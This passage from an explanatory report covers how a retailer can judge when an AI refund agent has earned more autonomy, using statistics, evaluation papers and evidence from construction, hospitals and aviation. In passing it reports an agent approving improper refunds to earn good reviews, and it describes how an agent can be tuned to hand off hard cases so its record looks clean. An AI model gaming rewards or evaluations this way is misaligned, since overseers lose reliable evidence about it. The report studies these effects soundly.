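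The retailer's problem is easier than certifying a flight computer. If the retailer finds most critical errors, a period with none recorded can show whether they happen as often as once in 1,000 refunds. But if even one disclosure in 10,000 refunds is too many, a 90-day record can't show that the agent is good enough, and the retailer needs other evidence or a control that prevents the error.

### What Bayesian methods add

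A Bayesian calculation combines the clean record with what the retailer believed beforehand. Suppose earlier tests suggest an 80% chance that the agent is good, with one critical error in 10,000 refunds, and a 20% chance that it is poor, with one in 1,000. If the retailer finds every error, a clean period reduces the chance that the agent is poor from 20% to about 1%. With a detection rate of 0.14, the result is

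(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 14%.

This answers the question the head of customer service is asking, which the 95% limit does not. It also lets her include evidence from tests, other agents or earlier periods. The difficulty is choosing the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula for the chance of surviving a further time t is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe the observer's starting belief. Their even chance is the result when a is 1 and b is 0, which treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible, including very high ones. With a left at 1, b works like an amount of earlier failure-free work that the observer is willing to credit.

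If the retailer counts its tests on stored cases as 5,000 clean refunds, then before the qualifying period it would put the chance of 3,600 refunds without a critical error at 5,000/8,600, or 58%. After a clean period with a detection rate of 0.14, the chance for the next 3,600 refunds is 5,504/9,104, or 60%. Almost all the confidence comes from the decision to count the tests as clean refunds. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for a system that needs a median time to failure of a million hours but is tested for only 1,000. An observer who accepts the system after that test must essentially have believed that it met the requirement before the test began.

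A vendor's good reputation is weak evidence that its next agent will be satisfactory. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a vendor with eight satisfactory agents and no failures, that leaves a 10% chance that the ninth is unsatisfactory. Even this estimate assumes that the ninth agent resembles the others.

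A 95% confidence limit comes from a procedure that is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true error rate. A Bayesian limit has no such guarantee for an agent that is much worse than the starting belief allowed for. The retailer could report both limits and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the Bayesian limit depends mostly on the starting belief.

### New methods for AI agents

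Two papers from late 2026 adapt these ideas to AI agents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) covers kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. A developer can repair or plan for known faults, so the remaining danger is that the next session produces a new kind. The paper gives an upper limit on the probability of this happening, which stays valid however often the developer checks it.

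Their method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least u. Each session without one multiplies the stake by 1 + λu, where λ sets the size of the bet, and each new kind of failure shrinks the stake. Once the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence. If λ is 1 and no failure appears in n sessions, the stake reaches that level when (1 + u)^n = 20, so u is again about 3/n. The full method combines bets with many sizes and starting dates, because a tester finds many new failures early and few later.

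Li and colleagues tested this approach on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had helped sort the failures into 538 kinds. The researchers needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, because new kinds kept appearing. If there had been no failures, about 30 sessions would have been enough. A short list of critical errors can miss this pattern. An agent can go 90 days without making any of the retailer's five critical errors and still produce new kinds of minor failure every week, which suggests that the retailer hasn't yet seen everything the agent might do.

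The method also works with a cheap grader that makes mistakes, as long as every true failure has some chance of being checked against the correct answer. In one version, the number of sessions needing such a check fell from 3,045 to 896, but total sessions rose to 8,943. That could be a good tradeoff for a retailer that pays clerks by the hour and already handles thousands of refunds.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators start the agent at each step in turn and see whether it reaches the next. If it fails every time, they have a clean record of single attempts, but a deployed agent might try hundreds of times.

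In a published test, an agent failed all ten runs at each of four steps. According to a reanalysis, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, there is at most a 1% chance that it completes the task within 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single step counts as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on assumptions that the test can't check.

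A retailer faces a similar problem with a persistent fraudster. He might get an order number from the agent in one conversation and a delivery date in another, then use both to pass as the customer in a third. He keeps what he has learned even if the agent starts each conversation afresh. A record of conversations judged one at a time would be little help in estimating his chances of success.

### When the calculation does not apply

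All the limits so far depend on the assumptions behind them, and the refund agent could break each one.

Errors may come in clusters. Suppose the agent skips the identity check only when the order system is overloaded, which happens on one day in 300, and then discloses 12 addresses that day. Its average error rate is 12 in 12,000 refunds, or one in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the agent would have a 3% chance of a clean 90 days with full detection, but because they all fall on one day, it has a 74% chance. For a fault like this, the retailer has 90 independent observations, one per day, rather than 3,600, so it can conclude only that bad days make up less than about 3.3% of all days. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a hidden factor decides whether both steps of a task succeed. If the factor is present 1% of the time, the agent completes the task 1%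 of the time, whereas multiplying the two steps' success rates as if they were independent gives 0.01%.

Hard cases may come up too rarely to test the agent. If one request in 400 comes from an impersonator, the agent meets nine of them in 3,600 refunds. Handling all nine correctly is consistent with failing 28% of such attempts. If fraudsters learned of the higher payment limit and attempts rose to one a day, the agent could give out an address every three or four days. Faults can also cause errors much more rarely than this. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

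Staged impersonations in a test environment would help. If the agent resisted all 300 of them, the limit for attempts of that kind would be 1%. The retailer can also combine tests and live work in one calculation if it knows how the mix of cases differs between them. In the version by Li and colleagues, if impersonations are 20 times as common in the test as in live use, each test failure on an impersonation counts as one-twentieth of a failure. This correction requires knowing the future mix of cases, which is difficult when fraudsters choose part of it.

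A clean record is much weaker evidence if the retailer tries several agents until one passes. If every error is detected, an agent that errs once in 1,000 refunds has a 3% chance of passing. If the retailer tries ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 24%. To compensate, the retailer could require about 6,400 clean refunds from each of the ten instead of 3,600.

Repeated attempts by a single agent have the same effect. If the count restarts after every critical error but nobody repairs anything, the agent that errs once in 1,000 refunds has about a 30% chance of completing 3,600 refunds in a row without a critical error at some point within a year. Restarting only after a repair reduces this problem, as long as the repair works. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the related point that a rule chosen after the results are in needs a new calculation of how often it goes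 wrong. An owner who picks the best 90 days out of the past year hasn't met a 90-day requirement.

The last assumption is that the agent will do the same work after promotion. For refunds between $200 and $500, n is zero, so the record supports no limit. The weighting method can't help, because it requires that every kind of case in future use could have appeared in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the step from test to deployment the "transport assumption" and stress that the test doesn't check it. They also cite 2024 work which found that estimates built from prepared starting points can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

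Having clerks check the agent's proposals for larger refunds would help only a little. With four such requests a day, the retailer would have 360 proposals after 90 days. Even if none contained a critical error and the clerks would have noticed any that did, the upper limit on the critical error rate for larger refunds would be 0.8%, ten times the figure for 3,600 fully checked refunds. The retailer also can't learn from the proposals how fraudsters will behave once the agent can pay $500 by itself, because until then they have no reason to try to get that much from it.

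## How a zero requirement changes what people and agents do

The calculations so far assume that people behave the same whether or not the record decides a promotion. But a zero requirement gives the people around the refund agent reasons to record fewer critical errors. It also gives the agent's developers a reason to steer it away from cases where it might make one.

A zero requirement puts almost all of the pressure on the first error. If promotion depended on an error rate, one more error among 30 would barely matter. Under a zero requirement, the first confirmed error makes the agent's owner restart the qualifying period, and a second one before the repair sets her back almost no further. She also loses more when the error comes later, since an error on day 85 wastes 85 clean days, compared with five for an error on day 5. If people explain errors away, they probably do it most near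 the end of a period. An auditor with records from several agents could check whether dismissals become more common in the last month.

There is little direct evidence from AI agents. Bara, IDC, AWS and the software company GitLab publish advice on giving agents more autonomy, but none reports how staff or developers behaved once an agent's promotion depended on its record. The closest case is the agent that IBM found approving improper refunds because customers rewarded it with good reviews, but that case involved customer reviews rather than a zero requirement. Most of the evidence therefore comes from construction, hospitals and aviation.

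### Recording fewer errors

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices at three American training programmes, 85% of those approached. On sites that disciplined workers for getting hurt, 24% of apprentices said that colleagues reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% on other sites. Only 70 apprentices worked on the sites with discipline, and respondents gave impressions rather than counts, so the survey can't show how many injuries went unreported.

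One of the apprentices had worked under a rule much like a zero requirement. Monforton (2012) reproduces a comment in which the apprentice describes an employer that needed a "0% accident policy" to keep a contract with a major company. The apprentice had the strong impression that getting hurt would mean losing the job.

The evidence that bonuses for low injury counts discourage reporting is weaker. In the survey by Lipscomb and colleagues, sites that rewarded individuals for having no injuries had somewhat better reporting than other sites. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, identified six studies of safety incentive programmes. Two examined injury reporting, and neither found an effect, though experts and industry officials told GAO that they suspected one.

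People also fail to report for reasons unrelated to targets. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies, in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or to a compensation programme. Their reasons included fear, the time and effort of reporting, and the belief that the injury was minor or part of the job. Staff at a retailer with a long error form would leave some errors unreported for the same reasons, even if nobody cared about the promotion.

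The comparison applies to the clerk who might report an error and the owner who has to answer for it, not to the refund agent, which has no job to lose. It applies most closely when a retailer blames its staff for what the agent does. It matters less for errors that payment software logs automatically, because no one has to decide to report them.

### Classifying errors downwards

People can also record an error but put it in a category that doesn't count. The retailer's list allows this because it has exclusions. For example, an agent's payment to the wrong account is a critical error unless the order record was already wrong, so an owner who wants a period with no critical errors will look hard for a fault in the order record.

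Hospitals in the United States face a similar temptation. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, penalises them financially for infections that patients catch in hospital, but relies on their own claims to learn where an infection began. Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, compared states with strict and light reporting rules. Hospitals under light rules more often recorded infections caught in hospital as present on arrival, perhaps unintentionally. According to Medical Xpress (2019), as many as 18.5% of the infections that those hospitals labelled "present on admission" had begun in the hospital.

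The comparison fits well because in both cases an interested party fills in the field that decides whether an event counts. It also gives a reason to distrust the cleanest record. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) points out that hospitals with higher reported rates may be the better ones, because they may report more truthfully. The researchers recommend more mandatory reporting and targeted audits. At the retailer, an auditor could recheck every case that an exclusion kept off the list, since there would be few of them.

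Penalties don't always fail. *Financial penalty associated with a decline in hospital-acquired complications in Australia* (Slawomirski, Otahal and colleagues, 2025) links a penalty to fewer complications. Under such a scheme, either safer care or recording complications as something else would reduce the count. The retailer has an advantage because it can take the account number from the payment processor, whose records the owner can't edit.

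### Narrowing the list

The owner can also influence the list before the next period. Each dispute leads to a request for a new exclusion, and many of these requests are reasonable. The approvers might define "one request" after the dispute over the coat and boots, and then excuse duplicate payments caused by a broken tool. After a few periods, the zero requirement could be much easier to meet without anyone having acted dishonestly.

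If the agent averages two recorded critical errors per period, its chance of a period with none is about 14%. If new exclusions remove half of those errors from the count, the chance rises to 37%, even though the agent has not improved.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. England's list of Never Events has lost entries, such as removal of the wrong tooth, but NHS England gave a safety reason for that. There was also pressure to keep events on the list. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* covers a proposal to limit the list to events that strong safeguards can prevent. Of the 109 supporters who commented, ten would back the proposal only if events from their own speciality stayed on the list. Some focus-group members said the framework helped them win funding for equipment and improvement projects. A data-protection officer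 might defend the entry on disclosed addresses for similar reasons, which is another argument for making her an approver.

The retailer can measure the effect of any new exclusion by applying both the old and new lists to the last period's cases. If the agent passes only under the new list, the approvers should know that before they sign.

### Reviewers who stop checking closely

A reviewer who rarely finds an error will tend to look less carefully. If the refund agent makes one critical error in 1,000 refunds, the 720 refunds in her sample will contain fewer than one on average, so she could approve every refund over the 90 days and be right each time.

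*The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges a weakness in its own promotion rule, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. It therefore recommends monitoring the reviewer's engagement, with occasional seeded checks.

Less careful reviewing also makes promotion easier. Suppose the reviewer goes from catching 70% of errors to catching 35%. The agent that errs once in 1,000 refunds then has a 78% chance of a clean record, up from 60%. Neither the owner nor the reviewer would see anything wrong, because the only visible change would be fewer reported problems.

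A high volume of recommendations makes this worse. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the finance-software company Basware argues that people who receive a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime end up just clicking. He wants every case to come with the reason it needs review, and he wants reviewers to have enough time and the freedom to refuse. GitLab says a checkpoint that nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence. Both companies sell software in this market, and neither offers measurements to support its claims.

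The refund agent's reviewer has only eight cases a day, so her problem is boredom more than overload. Planted errors would help, and so would asking her to record ordinary mistakes, which she will see more often. The software could also log whether she opened the payment record before approving a refund. An approval after two seconds is good evidence that she didn't check properly, though taking longer doesn't prove that she did.

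### Agents that hand over the difficult cases

A developer can reduce an agent's critical errors by making it ask for help more often. If the refund agent passes a case to a clerk, the clerk decides it, so the agent can't get it wrong. The developer only has to change an instruction or lower the level of doubt at which the agent stops and asks.

Suppose the agent hands over the hardest 30% of its requests to clerks. In 90 days, they would decide 1,080 cases, taking 54 hours at three minutes each, and the agent would complete the other 2,520. If the agent handed over all nine impersonation attempts the retailer expects in that time, its record would contain no evidence of how it handles an impersonator without a clerk.

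Handing a case over can be the right choice. A good agent should ask a clerk about a suspicious caller, and GitLab advises companies to read a rising rate of requests for help as a sign that the system isn't going beyond its evidence. If the agent keeps handing over the same cases after promotion, its clean record is still relevant. The record becomes less relevant if someone later reduces the handovers to save clerks' time, because the agent will then decide cases that it avoided throughout the qualifying period.

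GitLab also lists the share of work an agent completes without help among its signals for more autonomy. An owner who needs both a high completion rate and no critical errors can't improve her agent's chances just by handing over more cases. But she can still hand over a few dangerous cases, which barely affect the completion rate and matter most for the promotion.

### Whether zero targets prevent serious harm

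Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, looked for a reduction in serious harm that might make these effects tolerable. In four years of accident data from the British safety regulator, they found that people on projects with a zero policy were slightly more likely to suffer a fatal or life-changing accident, though they urged caution about the result.

*Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a hostile critique by the accident investigation firm Neucom, gives the numbers.

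| | Contractors with a zero policy | Contractors without one |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

The difference is small. Based on these rounded rates, and assuming accidents happen independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. Turnover is also a rough substitute for hours worked. Neucom objects that the researchers classified companies from their websites, which can't show what happened on site. He also argues that three of the four deaths involved a contractor that had adopted a zero policy only on paper. Moving those three deaths to the other group would hardly change the rates, but moving the contractor's other injuries and turnover might. The study provides weak evidence that zero policies cause harm and no evidence that they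 prevent it.

Little of this applies directly to an AI agent. A construction company's zero policy covers every accident and is meant to influence thousands of workers, whereas the retailer's requirement covers five outcomes and decides one promotion. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) suggests that such targets may inspire some workers and cause others, who think them unattainable, to lose interest. An agent's owner could plausibly lose interest too. If her agent has a 3% chance of getting through a period without a critical error, she may stop trying to improve it and focus on getting the rule changed.

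English hospitals provide more useful evidence. Some Never Events became rarer, and according to NHS England these were the ones with stronger controls, such as equipment that makes the mistake physically impossible. Events whose prevention depended on people being careful stayed about as common, so listing an outcome did not seem to reduce it. However, changes to the list make the trends hard to assess. In the year to March 2026, wrong-site surgery and objects left inside patients accounted for 287 of the 403 provisional cases in NHS England's data.

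Respondents to the consultation also complained about blame. The body that investigates safety failures in English health care wanted to abolish the framework, partly because it "exposes staff to undue scrutiny". Of 864 responses (854 in NHS England's summary), 66% considered the framework unfit, with 18% favouring abolition and 48% a replacement. Another 26% wanted to keep it with a stricter list.

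For the refund agent, this is an argument for putting effort into controls. A payment tool that refuses unknown cards will prevent more misdirected refunds than an entry on a list. The retailer can also build such controls more easily than a hospital can, since software carries out every payment. But the entry is also meant to stop the retailer from promoting an agent before fixing a known fault, and the hospital data can't show whether a list works for that.

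### Error budgets

Google's reliability engineers popularised an alternative to a zero requirement, the error budget, which is the amount of failure a software service may have in a set period. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over four weeks, the budget is the remaining 0.1%. While some of the budget is left, developers may release changes as usual. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent repairs until the service meets its target again.

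The retailer could set a budget of 1% for ordinary errors, such as a $15 overpayment. The reviewer sees only 720 refunds, so the budget would allow seven errors in her sample. If she finds every error in the sample, an agent that makes ordinary errors on 0.5% of refunds would stay within the budget about 97% of the time, and one that makes them on 2% would do so about 3% of the time. The budget separates good agents from poor ones far better than a zero requirement does, provided the errors are common enough to count.

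People also have less reason to hide an error, because the third of seven has very little effect on the owner. But the pressure moves to the eighth error, which uses up the budget, and an owner with four errors to spare in the last week might take a risk she would otherwise avoid. A freeze on changes suits AI agents particularly well, because every change to an agent weakens the evidence from its earlier work.

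The main objection to an error budget is that some outcomes should have no allowance. If the budget were two disclosed addresses per quarter, staff would conclude that the first two were acceptable, and the retailer might leave the fault in place until a third customer's address was disclosed. A budget also works poorly for rare errors, because a sample of 720 refunds will usually contain none, whether the agent is good or mediocre.

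A combined design avoids most of these problems by setting a budget for ordinary errors and requiring zero of a few grave ones. Bara's rule already does this by limiting the ordinary error rate and separately forbidding critical errors. The table shows a version for the retailer, with illustrative figures.

| Outcome | Allowance in 90 days | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 7 in the 720 reviewed refunds | No promotion, and no changes except repairs, until the agent completes a period within budget |
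| Losses from misapplying one policy rule | $5,000 | A critical error under the fifth entry |
| Disclosed data, wrong accounts, evaded limits, unauthorised promises | None | Immediate restriction, then a repair and a new qualifying period |

The middle row is a budget in dollars, so the retailer's original list already included a budget. With a short list, staff can report nearly every mistake without ending anyone's chance of promotion. They may still be tempted not to report the few grave errors, so the retailer can concentrate its independent checks on those.

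### Protecting people who report

Aviation has been persuading people to admit mistakes for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing what they send. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

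The retailer could copy this for its staff. A clerk who admits to approving the wrong account, or a reviewer who realises she missed a disclosure last week, should face no discipline for the mistake. The survey by Lipscomb and colleagues suggests that avoiding punishment should come first. NHS England similarly wants its new framework to make staff "feel confident to report and learn".

Protecting the agent is harder to justify. If only the current limit kept a near miss from becoming a critical error, that is good evidence against raising the limit, however honestly the owner reported it. But an owner who gains nothing by reporting may keep quiet. One compromise would be to shorten the new qualifying period, say from 90 days to 60, when the owner reports a near miss before anyone else finds it. The concession shouldn't extend to completed critical errors, just as the aviation scheme excludes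 accidents. No one has tested this for AI agents.

The comparison is limited because American aviation has enough people to keep a reporter anonymous, while a retailer with three clerks will know at once who wrote a report. Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. The retailer should use them to find faults, not count them to decide whether the agent is improving.

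### Paying people to find errors

GAO distinguishes two kinds of safety bonus. A rate-based programme might give workers $100 each if nobody reports an injury all year, while a behaviour-based one might give a gift card to someone who points out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based programmes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. One of the federal safety regulator's voluntary programmes bars members from using rate-based bonuses.

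The BP refinery in Texas City had tied bonuses to low injury and illness rates before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The disaster shows that a company can reward low injury counts while missing a much greater danger, although a single case can't establish that the bonuses kept workers silent.

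At the retailer, a bonus for the owner after a period with no recorded critical errors would add to every pressure described so far. Paying $50 to whoever finds a critical error would counter those pressures by giving the reviewer a reason to keep looking. It would cost little because such errors are rare. The retailer should pay only once the error is confirmed, to discourage speculative reports, and should exclude anyone who helped cause it. Research on safety rewards is too limited to estimate how many more errors people would find.

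### A minimum number of unaided cases

To limit excessive handover, the retailer can count only the refunds that the agent completes by itself. If the retailer requires 3,600 of these and the agent hands over 30% of its requests, the qualifying period lasts 129 days instead of 90. The owner of a cautious agent therefore waits longer, which is fair because the retailer is learning about the agent more slowly.

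The agent could reach the total of 3,600 by completing only easy cases, so the retailer could add minimums for particular kinds of work, such as 100 refunds that depend on a photograph of damage. But a minimum can push an agent to act when it should ask. If the agent has completed only 90 of these refunds with a week left, its developers have a reason to make it bolder. The retailer can reduce this pressure by extending the period until the agent reaches the minimum.

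Some cases are too dangerous or too rare for any minimum. The agent should not have to handle 20 suspected impersonators alone just to complete its record. In these cases, it can propose a decision and let the clerk make it, as with refunds above $200. The retailer should also set the handover rules before the period starts and keep them after promotion. If it later wants the agent to hand over fewer cases, it should treat that as another promotion and ask for evidence on the additional cases the agent would decide.
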